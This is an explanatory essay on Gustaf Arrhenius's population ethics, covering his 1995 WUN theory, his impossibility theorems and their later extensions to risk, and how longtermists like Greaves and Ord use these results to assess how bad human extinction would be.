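# Gustaf Arrhenius's Population Ethics and the Case for Preventing Human Extinction

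## Why the badness of extinction depends on population ethics, and Arrhenius's first theory (1984–1995)

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. Human extinction is the extreme case, because everyone alive would die and nobody would come after them. How bad extinction would be therefore depends partly on whether it is a loss when a life that would have gone well never begins.

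The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) raised the issue at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before it. The philosopher Tim Campbell recounts in the Institute for Futures Studies' *New book to further the legacy of Derek Parfit* that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit saw the biggest difference between the two wars, because only the second takes away humanity's entire future.

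How the second gap compares with the first depends on whether we count only the people killed or also the lives that would have followed. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills 80 million more. If only those deaths count, the second gap is about one ninety-ninth of the first. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now, also count the future lives. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) gives 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate of their expected number. If the survivors of the smaller war rebuild and those later lives count in full, the second gap is more than a million times the first.

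Public opinion fits Campbell's description. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants wanted extinction prevented, but did not think it uniquely bad compared with catastrophes that allow recovery. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% to 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample called extinction within the next hundred years a bad outcome. Another 6% to 9% called it good, and the rest, a fifth to a quarter, said neither. Determining which gap really is larger requires a way of ranking populations, which such surveys cannot provide.

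### How to count people who never exist

A population axiology is a ranking of possible populations by how good they are, where the populations may differ in the number and identity of their people. Each life has a welfare level, which is how well the whole life goes for the person living it. Welfare is positive if the life is good for that person, negative if it is bad, and neutral if it is neither.

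On the total view, one population is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. If a couple has a child whose lifetime welfare is +60, and the birth affects nobody else, the world is better by 60. Extinction is therefore an enormous loss, provided that future lives would be good on balance.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. If the couple stays childless, nobody exists who has missed out on the 60, so people who hold this view usually conclude that creating the child would not in itself have been an improvement. If that is right, the 10¹⁶ absent lives do not count in Parfit's comparison.

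But if the couple knew that their child would live in constant agony, most of us would say that having the child makes things worse. The Asymmetry is the view that adding a miserable life makes things worse, but adding a happy life does not make them better.

Person-affecting views run into the non-identity problem. Suppose a government adopts a cheap energy system that leaves people three centuries from now with poor lives, though lives still worth living. A cleaner system would have led to much better lives. It would also have changed who met whom and when they conceived, so after some generations entirely different people would have been alive. The people in the poor future cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. The policy still seems bad, but it is hard to identify anyone for whom it is bad.

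The total view avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on who the people are. But it leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives there is a better one made up only of lives barely worth living. For example, ten people at +100 have 1,000 units of welfare in total, while 1,001 people at +1 have 1,001 units, so the larger population is better on the total view.

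Gustaf Arrhenius is a Swedish philosopher, professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University and director of the Institute for Futures Studies. He is best known for a series of impossibility theorems, which prove that no population axiology can meet a short list of conditions that almost everyone accepts.

Arrhenius has no sympathy for the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Précis Population Ethics* (2017), he describes two futures, one with ten billion people per generation whose lives are mostly short and barely worth living, and one with about a billion who live as well as the most fortunate do today. He expects most people to prefer the smaller population, and he considers the utilitarian case for a vastly larger one a reason to reject utilitarianism. He drew the same contrast in 1995, when he tried to build a theory that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

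### The elimination argument

In *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations* (1995), Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, a fellow philosopher on the same project, sought a moral principle to guide energy policy. The Swedish agency NUTEK funded the project. One of their opening cases concerns a uranium mine. Radiation gives the people nearby cancer and ruins their lives, while a great many electricity consumers, who would live well anyway, become slightly better off. On the total view, the mine is an improvement if there are enough consumers, however terrible the cancers. Arrhenius and Bykvist call this result the Interpersonal Absurdity and require any acceptable theory to avoid it. They say the same of trade-offs within one life, such as a medicine that makes childhood miserable so that every later moment can be just noticeably happier.

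One remedy is to stop counting happiness. Karl Popper had suggested minimising suffering instead of maximising happiness, and in 1958 R. N. Smart replied with the elimination argument. Suppose someone could end humanity instantly and painlessly. This would prevent all the suffering that would occur if humanity continued, so anyone whose only aim is to minimise suffering would have to do it, however much happiness the future would have held. Smart took this to refute Popper's principle.

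Arrhenius and Bykvist accept the argument and try to answer two defences of Popper. The first is that most people want to live, and that killing them frustrates this preference, which is itself an evil. They reply that a preference may be frustrated only if the person who has it is alive. Even if that is not so, the frustrations of the people alive now would probably weigh less than all the small pains of a very large future humanity. The second defence is that the argument relies on doubtful intuitions about people who do not yet exist. In response, they restate it for present people only, imagining that these people could have long and very satisfactory lives with many trivial pains. Because the pains add up, Popper's view still favours elimination. They call it "absurd" to recommend elimination when people could have such futures.

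They then raise a less expected objection, that counting only suffering gives victims of suffering poor protection. A scientist might be able to spare happy people their colds, but only through experiments that put a few subjects through horrendous pain. Each cold is a small disutility, but preventing enough of them would reduce total suffering despite the experiments. The Interpersonal Absurdity therefore returns. The view also gives no weight to happiness that comes without any suffering. A hedonist who counts only suffering must be indifferent to an operation that gives a patient a new heart and many more years of pure enjoyment.

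Milder versions do not satisfy them either. One gives absolute priority to the worst-off person and uses the welfare of others only to break ties. They imagine that everyone's past is worth 10. If humanity continues, an old man will feel a slight pain in his last minute and end on 9.9, while everyone else will reach 30. Elimination leaves everyone at 10, so it is better under this version because the worst-off person has 10 rather than 9.9. Multiplying all suffering by a fixed number does not help, because enough tiny gains will still outweigh any loss. They need a limit on how much the gains can add up to.

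### Theory WUN

Their answer is called WUN, for "Weak Unequal-weighted Negativism". It is negativist because bad counts for more than good, and weak because good still counts. It is unequal-weighted because the happiness of one moment or life may count for less than that of another.

The calculation starts with single moments. The value of a happy moment rises with its intensity but never reaches a limit, *g*, while the disvalue of an unhappy moment has no limit. To value a life, add up all the unhappy moments in full. Then put the happy ones in order from best to worst and multiply them by 1, α, α² and so on, where α lies between 0 and 1. A population gets the same treatment one level up. Call the negative lifetime values N₁ to Nₘ, and the positive ones P₁ to Pₗ, with the highest first. The value of the population is

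V = (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₘ) + (P₁ + βP₂ + β²P₃ + … + βˡ⁻¹Pₗ), where 0 < β < 1.

Because the weights shrink geometrically, the second bracket can never exceed the highest possible lifetime value divided by (1 − β). The first bracket has no lower bound. Because lives are ordered by value, a new happy life always raises the sum a little, so adding a happy person never makes a population worse.

The numbers in this example are not the authors' own. Suppose every happy life has a lifetime value of 100 and β is 0.9. The ceiling on positive value is then 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Suppose also that one life in every thousand is miserable, with a value of −10, only a tenth as far from zero as a happy life.

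| Number of lives | Miserable lives | Value under WUN | Plain sum of the same lifetime values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | about 990 | 99,890 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 900 | 998,900 |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 0 | 9,989,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about −9,000 | 99,890,000 |

The total is negative beyond about 100,000 lives, even though 999 of every 1,000 people are happy. The first hundred happy lives bring the positive side to within 0.03 of its ceiling. After that, each further thousand lives adds almost nothing to the positive side and subtracts 10 from the total. On this formula, a history that stops at 1,000 lives is therefore better than one that runs to 10,000. A β closer to 1 raises the ceiling and delays the point where the total turns negative, but the total still turns negative eventually if a fixed share of lives is bad and the number of lives keeps growing.

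Arrhenius and Bykvist recognize the general problem, though they do not work through a case like this. They define a "radical suffering" as a set of bad lives whose total disvalue is at least as great as the ceiling on positive value. A world that contains one is bad on the whole, however many happy people it contains. They also observe that a life with more happiness than suffering can still have negative lifetime value, because WUN dampens the happy moments but not the unhappy ones. The share of lives with negative value may therefore be larger than an ordinary calculation would suggest.

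Yet when they check WUN against their list of conditions, they write that elimination is "no problem", since happiness always has some weight. The condition requires only that the choice between eliminating humanity and letting it continue should not always depend on the suffering alone. WUN meets this condition because enough happiness can sometimes outweigh the suffering. But WUN can still rank survival as no better than elimination, as it does in the illustration. Smart's argument fails as a general refutation of WUN, but it still applies to large populations with a steady minority of bad lives.

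### What changes when numbers change

WUN in this form comes from a chapter mainly about trade-offs among people who exist anyway. For simplicity, the chapter also assumes that each world contains just one population. Extinction changes the number of people, and the next chapter covers choices that do this.

There they reject person-affecting views, and one of their reasons bears directly on extinction. Suppose Adam and Eve could either live alone or live equally well alongside a billion billion people as happy as they are and one person who is slightly unhappy. The person-affecting theory of the philosopher Jan Narveson, which includes the Asymmetry, implies that it is better that they live alone. Arrhenius and Bykvist call this "a quite extreme negativism". They prefer a weaker asymmetry, on which a new happy life improves the world, but less than an equal gain to someone who already exists,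 while a new miserable life counts in full.

The objection is a good one, but the implication they find extreme in Narveson's theory also follows from their own when the starting population is large enough. If a thousand happy people take the place of Adam and Eve, β stays at 0.9, and everyone is treated as part of one population, then the billion billion newcomers add practically nothing, and the one unhappy person makes it better for the original thousand to remain alone.

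For choices that change the number of people, they keep WUN's value function but give each population its own value, based on the periods that people spend in it. A "population" here is a group of contemporaries connected by chains of continuous interaction. Most people on Earth today belong to one such group, while an extreme hermit or a Martian does not. The authors argue that without some such boundary, the worth of a child born today could depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how well they lived. They then combine the populations' values by the same method, counting negative values in full and weighting positive ones, in descending order, by 1, χ, χ² and so on.

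This third round of dampening changes what the illustration implies. Suppose that each generation forms a separate population of 10,000, with the same mix of lives as before. Each generation is worth about 900, and each additional one makes the world slightly better, up to a limit of 900/(1 − χ), so the history never turns bad, however long it runs. Now suppose instead that each generation has a million members. Each is then worth about −9,000, and because these values add up without limit, every further generation makes the world worse. In the finished theory, then, whether a long future is good or bad depends on whether each generation, taken separately, has positive value, and not on its length alone.

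Because real generations have billions of members, whether their total value is positive depends heavily on β. In their uranium example, the authors use β = 0.99, which they describe as dampening "rather mildly". If happy lives are worth 100 and one life in a thousand is worth −10, the total then turns negative above about a million contemporaries. For eight billion contemporaries with the same mix, the total would be positive only if β exceeded 0.99999875. The authors leave the weights open because they think a theory should not be more precise than the intuitions behind it. They also don't estimate how many lives fall below zero, so the theory as they state it does not determine whether the actual human future is worth having.

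Later writers have nonetheless placed the work on one side of the debate. Greaves and Tarsney assume that human extinction would be very bad, at least in expectation, and in a footnote they cite chapter 3 of the 1995 report for "a contrary view", along with works by Althaus and Gloor and by Benatar. The citation is understandable, because the chapter sets limited value against unlimited disvalue, and a reader can derive the contrary view from it with suitable numbers. But when the authors explicitly discuss elimination, they treat recommending it as an absurdity to avoid, and they do not conclude in presenting WUN that humanity's end would be good.

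They were more worried about a different problem. Starting with a billion people with high welfare, we could add a billion trillion others whose lives are barely good, without affecting the first group. We could then raise total welfare slightly and share it equally among everyone. If the addition did not make things worse, and if sharing a larger total equally made them better, then the vast population whose lives are all barely good is better than the original one. This is the Repugnant Conclusion. Rejecting the first step means saying that adding happy people can make a population worse. That leads to what they call the Sadistic Conclusion, that it is sometimes better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

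Arrhenius and Bykvist block it at the second step. With β = 0.9, two people at 10 each are worth 10 + 9 = 19, while one at 10.95 and one at 9 are worth 10.95 + 8.1 = 19.05. The second pair ranks higher even though it has less total welfare and shares it less equally. Arrhenius and Bykvist call this a major drawback but accept it as the least bad of the three results. They also grant that one could reasonably read the three together as a proof that no acceptable welfare-based theory exists. Arrhenius spent much of the following decades developing that idea into theorems.

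## The impossibility theorems and their extension to risky choices (1999–2025)

In 1995, Arrhenius and Bykvist accepted WUN even though it can favour a less equal population with less total welfare. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius treated the same defect as a reason to reject GV, a principle described by the philosopher Theodore Sider that discounts the value of happy lives according to their rank. He showed that for any perfectly equal happy population of two or more people, some less equal population of the same size ranks higher on GV despite having less total welfare. WUN and GV use the same formula when every life is good, so the objection counts equally against his own earlier theory.

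Sider rejected GV for this reason, but he suspected that a satisfactory compromise theory was "just around the bend". Arrhenius replied that the search would lead instead to a proof that no acceptable theory exists. Unlike a refutation of a single theory, a proof that a set of requirements is inconsistent rules out every theory that would have to meet them, including theories nobody has thought of. In *Population ethics under risk*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023) later defended this approach on the grounds that the search for new theories had so far led only to more impossibility results.

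The theorem of 2000 applies only to complete rankings, so a critic could avoid it by arguing that some populations are incomparable. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) assumes neither that rankings are complete nor that anyone can measure how much better one life is than another. Arrhenius also paired each of its five conditions with a theory that violates it, to show that none is redundant. Maximin, for example, ranks populations by their worst-off member and gives that person too much priority. In his doctoral thesis, Arrhenius (2000) proved that no theory satisfies all of a series of weak conditions. By 2011 he had six theorems, and he favours the sixth.

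### The 2011 theorem

Earlier theorems all required an axiology to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare and Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept that conclusion, so those theorems did not challenge their views. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) therefore used a weaker requirement, that an axiology avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. According to this conclusion, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population made up of the terrible lives and lives barely worth living. Someone can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, for instance by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

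The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion because it ranks populations by their total welfare. A thousand lives at +100 have a total welfare of 100,000. If a second population has a thousand lives at −100, which total −100,000, adding 200,001 lives at +1 brings its sum to 100,001 and makes it better than the first. If a million people live at −100 instead of a thousand, 100,100,001 lives at +1 are enough.

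The theorem states that no population axiology satisfies all five of these conditions, other things being equal:

- Egalitarian Dominance: If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better. Ten people at 50 are better than ten people at 40.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: Raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives makes up for a slight loss to one person, however badly off that person is. If one person drops from −50 to −51, there is some number of others, perhaps a million, whose rise from 1 to 100 makes up for it.
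- Non-Elitism: Raising enough worse-off people makes up for a slight loss to one better-off person, if they all end up equal. If one person drops from 100 to 99, there is some number of others whose rise from 1 to 99 makes up for it.
- Weak Non-Sadism: There is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good. Perhaps a billion lives at −100 are enough. Adding lives at 1, however many, is then at least as good as adding that billion.
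- Weak Quality Addition: Whatever population exists already, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. For example, adding a million lives at 100 might be at least as good as adding a million at −100 and any number at 1.

The figures are illustrations, since the exact conditions refer only to the order of welfare levels. Most of the conditions require only that some number be large enough, with no size specified, which makes them hard to reject. Weak Quality Addition is slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because it also applies when other people already exist.

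### How the proof works

Arrhenius turns the conditions about slight losses into conditions about large ones by applying them repeatedly. Let levels 1, 2 and 3 be the three lowest positive welfare levels. Repeated use of Non-Elitism brings any number of excellent lives down to level 2, provided that enough people rise from level 1 to level 2. If raising just one worse-off person always makes up for one person's one-level loss, the group that must move down doubles with each step, so bringing one person from level 100 to level 2 involves 2⁹⁸ people, or about 3 × 10²⁹.

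General Non-Extreme Priority does the same for terrible lives. Lowering one person from level 3 to −50 takes 53 slight steps. If making up for each step requires raising a thousand other people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones, then raising 53,000 people makes up for the whole fall. Enough excellent lives can therefore make up for any number of terrible ones. Together with Weak Quality Addition, this implies what Arrhenius calls Restricted Quality Addition, the claim that adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any sufficiently large number of lives barely worth living.

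The contradiction concerns two populations. Mixed contains excellent lives and terrible lives, and Crowd contains a vast number of lives at levels 1 and 2.

Mixed is better than Crowd. Applying General Non-Extreme Priority repeatedly shows that Mixed is at least as good as a population in which the terrible lives and some of the excellent lives have all moved to level 3. Restricted Quality Addition implies that this second population is at least as good as a third, in which a vast number of lives at level 3 replace the remaining excellent lives. Everyone in this last population is at level 3, so Egalitarian Dominance implies that it is better than a Crowd of the same size.

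But Crowd is also at least as good as Mixed. By repeated Non-Elitism, Crowd is at least as good as a population containing all of Mixed's excellent lives and a vast number of lives at level 1. By Weak Non-Sadism, that population is at least as good as Mixed, which has terrible lives in place of the lives at level 1.

The proof covers all logically possible populations, so the size of these populations is not a flaw in it. In both of his early papers, Arrhenius mentions that one could limit the ranking to populations that the laws of nature allow, but he does not pursue the idea. This restriction might matter to someone who only wants to compare futures that could happen.

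In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas gave shorter proofs of all six theorems and found a mistake in this one. Weak Quality Addition, as Arrhenius states it, allows the number of terrible lives to depend on who already exists. To derive Restricted Quality Addition, Arrhenius chooses a number of terrible lives that suits the existing population, then adds enough excellent lives to make up for them. But the enlarged population may require a different number of terrible lives, and so a different number of excellent ones, which makes the derivation circular.

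Thomas proves a slightly weaker conclusion instead. Turning it back into an impossibility theorem requires a stronger version of Weak Quality Addition, in which the same number of terrible lives at the same level works for every existing population. This version is almost as plausible as the original. Someone who thinks that no crowd of people with lives barely worth living could make up for a million people in torment is unlikely to think so for only some existing populations.

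### The ways out and what they imply about extinction

Anyone who wants a ranking must reject one of the conditions or an assumption behind the proof. The table below applies several views to extinction, leaving aside the harm to those who die. The verdicts come from applying each view's formula to everyone who ever lives, and are not Arrhenius's own. In the example, a hundred people have lived at welfare level 50, and a thousand more will live at level 40 unless humanity dies out first.

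Two rows cover the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's Theory X′ and Sider's GV. Both are bounded-value views, on which extra good lives add less and less value. Theory X′ multiplies average welfare by a factor that grows with population size towards a ceiling. The example uses a dampening factor of 0.9 for both views, and 10 as the critical level. Lexical Totalism puts goods such as autonomy and love above any amount of lower goods such as mild pleasure.

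| View | What it gives up | When extinction is a loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Weak Quality Addition | If future welfare would be positive in sum | Extinction is worse by 40,000 |
| Average | Weak Non-Sadism | If future lives would raise the average for all of history | Extinction is better, with an average of 50 instead of 40.9 |
| Critical-level | Weak Non-Sadism | If future lives would on average be above the critical level | Extinction is worse by 30,000 |
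| Theory X′ | Weak Non-Sadism | With a large past population, almost only if future lives would raise the average | Extinction is better, with a value of about 500 instead of 409 |
| GV | Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority | If future lives would add value after dampening, but the loss is limited | Extinction is worse by about 0.01 |
| Lexical Totalism | None of the five, but it denies that slight steps connect all welfare levels | If higher goods would outweigh higher bads, with lower goods breaking ties | Depends on the higher goods in the thousand lives |

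The average view violates Weak Non-Sadism because any fixed number of terrible lives barely changes the average of a large enough happy population, while enough lives at 1 pull it down almost to 1. Theory X′ violates it for the same reason, since it behaves like the average view when populations are large. The 1999 paper gives a simple example for the critical-level view. If the critical level is 10, adding ten lives at 5 contributes −50, while adding one life at −10 contributes only −20, so it is better to add the miserable life.

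GV violates Non-Elitism because of its dampening. Suppose one person drops from 100 to 99 while a hundred others are already at 99. Raising any number of people from 1 to 99 then adds less than 0.03 to the total value, which cannot make up for the loss of 1. Capping the total view instead, with a bounded function that always rises with total welfare, would leave its ranking of populations unchanged, so it would still imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

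The average view, the critical-level view and Theory X′ all violate Weak Non-Sadism, but they disagree about extinction in the example. Someone who is sure that this is the condition to reject would therefore still not know how bad extinction is.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to deny that "better than" is transitive, as Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested. Mixed could then be better than a third population, and the third better than Crowd, without Mixed being better than Crowd. Arrhenius replies that he can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, without using transitivity. The result is a moral dilemma, in which every available action is wrong.

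### Lexical views and slight risks

Lexical Totalism appears to be the best of these options, because it satisfies all five conditions. Arrhenius's proofs rule this out only if a finite number of slight steps separates any two welfare levels. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021), Elliott Thornley calls this assumption Finite Fine-Grainedness and credits Thomas and the philosopher Erik Carlson with pointing it out. A case from Roger Crisp casts doubt on the assumption. A soul can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the mildly pleasant life of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same slight amount, but many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

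Lexical Totalism represents each life by two numbers, one for higher goods and one for lower goods. It adds up each kind across the population and compares the totals of higher goods first. The proof requires a series of slight steps from an excellent life to one barely worth living. Under Lexical Totalism, a slight step changes only the lower goods, so no such series exists.

One objection is that higher goods also come in small amounts. People can have slightly more or less autonomy, and if this makes their lives only slightly better or worse, a series of slight steps might cross the gap after all. Jacob Nebel has replied that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful at all, not how meaningful it is. Carlson and James Griffin suggest that an excellent life may need several goods together, so losing any one of them makes a large difference.

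Thornley avoids this dispute by replacing slight losses with slight risks. His Risky Non-Elitism requires that enough extra pleasure for other people can make up for some tiny increase in one person's risk of falling from a life with autonomy to a life of mere pleasure. Suppose the increase is one in a thousand and fifty others are enough. After a thousand such increases, the person is certain to lose the life with autonomy, and the extra pleasure of 50,000 people has made up for it. This is ordinary Non-Elitism, now applied to a loss that no series of slight losses could add up to. Thornley makes a similar change to General Non-Extreme Priority, and the contradiction returns.

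The increase in risk can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Thornley compares it to a coin that lands heads with that probability. If someone had flipped the coin a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of having seen a single head would be below 10⁻⁷³. On Lexical Totalism, no amount of lower goods for others could justify imposing this risk on one person, because even a minute expected loss of higher goods outweighs them. Thornley's condition requires the same fifty people to suffice as compensation whether the risk is rising from zero or about to reach certainty. A defender of Lexical Totalism might object that the compensation needed could depend on the starting level of risk, but it is hard to see why it would when the increase is this small.

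### When nobody knows which population will result

Arrhenius's original conditions do not cover options with several possible outcomes, so an axiology could avoid contradicting itself about such options by treating them all as equally good. Because every real policy, including any effort to prevent extinction, could lead to different populations, the theorems might seem not to matter in practice.

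Arrhenius and Stefánsson, in a paper that appeared in print in 2025, close this gap with State-Wise Dominance. This principle says that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state, and better if its outcome is also better in some state that has a chance of occurring. Suppose a coin toss decides the outcome of two policies. On heads, both lead to the same population. On tails, one leads to Mixed and the other to Crowd. State-Wise Dominance then ranks the policies in the same way as Mixed and Crowd, so any contradiction about the populations becomes a contradiction about the policies. The same method works for every impossibility theorem about outcomes that are certain. However, their framework represents welfare by real numbers, which implies Finite Fine-Grainedness, so lexical views still need Thornley's separate treatment.

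Risk also creates new problems. On the total view, with options ranked by expected value, a gamble that will almost certainly produce a miserable population can rank above a guaranteed happy one. Suppose the safe option is a thousand lives at welfare level 100, worth 100,000 in total. The gamble has a 99.9% chance of a thousand lives at −100 and a 0.1% chance of 200 million lives at 1. Its expected value is 200,000 − 99,900 = 100,100, so it ranks higher. The average and critical-level views have similar results if there is no limit to how good a life can be.

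Arrhenius and Stefánsson accept that this is a general feature of expected value when value has no upper limit, not one specific to population ethics. An upper limit would prevent it, and Arrhenius's own 1995 theory had one. They say they are sceptical of such limits, but that their results may be a reason to reconsider them.

### Misery, happiness and what Arrhenius concludes

Knutsson (2024), a philosopher who gives priority to reducing suffering, does not think the theorems reveal a problem. Four of the six, including the 2011 theorem, assume that gains to people who are already happy can make up for someone else's misery. Knutsson rejects this. General Non-Extreme Priority, applied repeatedly, implies that enough such gains could make up for any number of hellish lives, which he finds "extremely implausible". The other two theorems compare different levels of positive welfare, which in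 his view does not exist. Arrhenius anticipated part of this objection in his thesis, where he noted that theorists with a "negativist inclination" might be bothered by what General Non-Extreme Priority implies.

A defender of General Non-Extreme Priority can reply that if the condition is false, then in some single step one person's slight loss matters more than raising any number of other people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones. Arrhenius similarly criticised maximin for giving too much weight to negative welfare. Knutsson accepts such results and also holds that the best possible population is zero. The theorems do not refute his position, because it is consistent. But Smart, and later Arrhenius and Bykvist, took this implication as a reason to reject such views.

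Knutsson is right, though, that Arrhenius sometimes overstates how widely people accept his conditions. In his 2017 précis, Arrhenius writes that "everyone seems to agree" a reasonable moral theory must meet them. He adds that the theorems are a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters when all else is equal, not only for utilitarianism.

Arrhenius's conclusions have varied in strength. In 2011 he wrote that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, and that we seem forced to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. He has not concluded that this makes practical decisions hopeless. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (2020), Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears offer two responses to the worry that disagreement about population axiology means we don't know which climate policies to pursue.

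Arrhenius is also more hopeful in the 2017 précis than in the 2011 paper. He grants that the theorems may lead some people to moral nihilism, the view that moral questions have no correct answers. But if nihilism were true, it would not be wrong to waste the earth's resources and leave future generations in misery, which he finds very hard to accept. He calls nihilism "only one of many possible conclusions" and says research on how to interpret the theorems is still in its infancy. He does not say which condition to give up, but suggests that solving the problem may mean abandoning ways of thinking that now seem reasonable.

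## How longtermists have used the results (2017–2025)

Longtermists need some way to judge how much preventing extinction is worth, even though philosophers disagree about which of Arrhenius's conditions to give up. Since 2017, several longtermists have either used his results to support their own position or tried to make this judgment without a settled ranking of populations.

### One cost among many

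If every population axiology has some implication that most people find unacceptable, the Repugnant Conclusion alone is not enough reason to reject the total view. In *Population axiology* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves reviews the main views, citing Arrhenius throughout, and finds a serious objection to each. She concludes that choosing between them seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

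Critical-level views illustrate the choice. With a critical level of 1, a large enough population at welfare level 2 is better than any population of excellent lives, which is hardly less repugnant than the original conclusion. If the critical level is raised to 30, the people in the vast population have fairly good lives, at 31, but adding fairly good lives at 29 can be worse than adding a few miserable ones.

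Greaves also points out, in favour of the total view, that every impossibility theorem so far includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative, and that the total view satisfies all the other conditions. Anyone who accepts these conclusions can therefore avoid all the impossibility results. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer recommend accepting the Repugnant Conclusion because they think our dislike of it comes from biases. William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, also leans towards accepting it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

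In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a view is not inadequate just because it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of population ethics. Arrhenius did not sign the statement, but Greaves, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord did, as did Stefánsson, Budolfson and Spears, who have all written papers with Arrhenius.

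His theorems support only part of this argument. They prove that the conditions conflict, but not that they are equally easy to give up, so accepting the Repugnant Conclusion could still be worse than giving up any of the other conditions. Accepting it also doesn't avoid every theorem. In their paper on climate policy, Arrhenius and colleagues point out that some of the theorems rely instead on avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept.

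Budolfson and Spears also extend the Repugnant Conclusion to cases where other people already exist, and prove that all the most commonly discussed views then imply some version of it. Suppose a thousand people have a welfare level of −100. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −98, but adding a million people at 1 raises it to about 0.9, so adding the million lives barely worth living is better even on the average view. Budolfson and Spears infer that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not a reasonable test of a view. Arrhenius knew of similar results but concluded instead that requiring views to avoid the extended version is too strong, because it rules out too many of them at once. He can still require them to avoid the original version, which the average view does.

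### Acting without knowing which view is right

If every view faces serious objections, we should be unsure which one is correct. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, draw this conclusion from a list of impossibility results that includes Arrhenius's. Given this uncertainty, they prefer to maximise expected moral value. This means multiplying the value that each view gives an option by the probability that the view is correct, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. If we instead followed the most probable view, and its probability was only 10%, we might choose an option that we are 90% sure is much worse.

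In their main example, seven billion people can each give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century, or 70 trillion future lives. On the total view, the reduction in risk is therefore worth 700 million lives, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million. On a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist, the sacrifice has no benefit, because extinction in this example prevents later generations from being born but doesn't cause anyone to die early. The total view has a probability of only 2% in the table.

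| View | Probability | Value of the sacrifice (millions of lives) | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2% | +693 | +13.9 |
| Person-affecting | 98% | −7 | −6.9 |

The sacrifice has a positive expected value, even though the agent is almost certain it is a mistake. The total view outweighs the other view whenever its probability is more than about 1% of the other's. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, one part in 100 million is enough.

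The total view prevails under moral uncertainty because its stakes grow with the population, while those of most rival views do not. On the total view, adding a person at 10 to a population at 50 always contributes 10. On the average view, it lowers the average by about 0.4 with a hundred existing people and by 0.00000004 with a billion. Some philosophers designed views to resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Greaves and Ord find that uncertainty between the two views produces the opposite pattern, with the average view guiding choices for small populations and the total view for large ones.

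Strictly, the view that prevails is a mixture of the total view and any critical-level views the agent takes seriously. An agent who assigns a probability of 40% to the total view and 10% to a critical level of 10 should act as if the critical level were 2. MacAskill uses this reasoning in his book to arrive at a low but positive critical level. Ord (2020) also considers uncertainty, arguing in Appendix B of *The Precipice* that preventing extinction is imperative even if we account for theories that might be indifferent to it.

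All of this requires a common scale for the theories. Suppose one option produces four people at 50 and another produces sixteen at 25. Choosing the second lowers the average by 25 and raises the total by 200, so an agent who gives the average and total views equal probability seems to have reason to choose the larger population. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its units. If we multiply all its values by a million, it ranks every population as before, but the agent now seems to have reason to choose the smaller one.

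Greaves and Ord avoid this problem in the extinction example by assuming that both views put the same value on benefits to existing people. That assumption is reasonable here because the two views disagree only about whose welfare counts. Other methods give theories equal influence by equalising the range or variance of the values they assign, and Greaves and Ord admit that with such methods "all bets are off".

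The rule can also give too much influence to theories we consider very unlikely. Greaves and Ord agree that someone who is more than 99.9999% sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad shouldn't do it just because there is a tiny chance that it is good enough to outweigh this. But they reply that nobody should give the total and critical-level views such a low probability. They suggest at least 1%, which makes preventing extinction more like insuring a house against fire.

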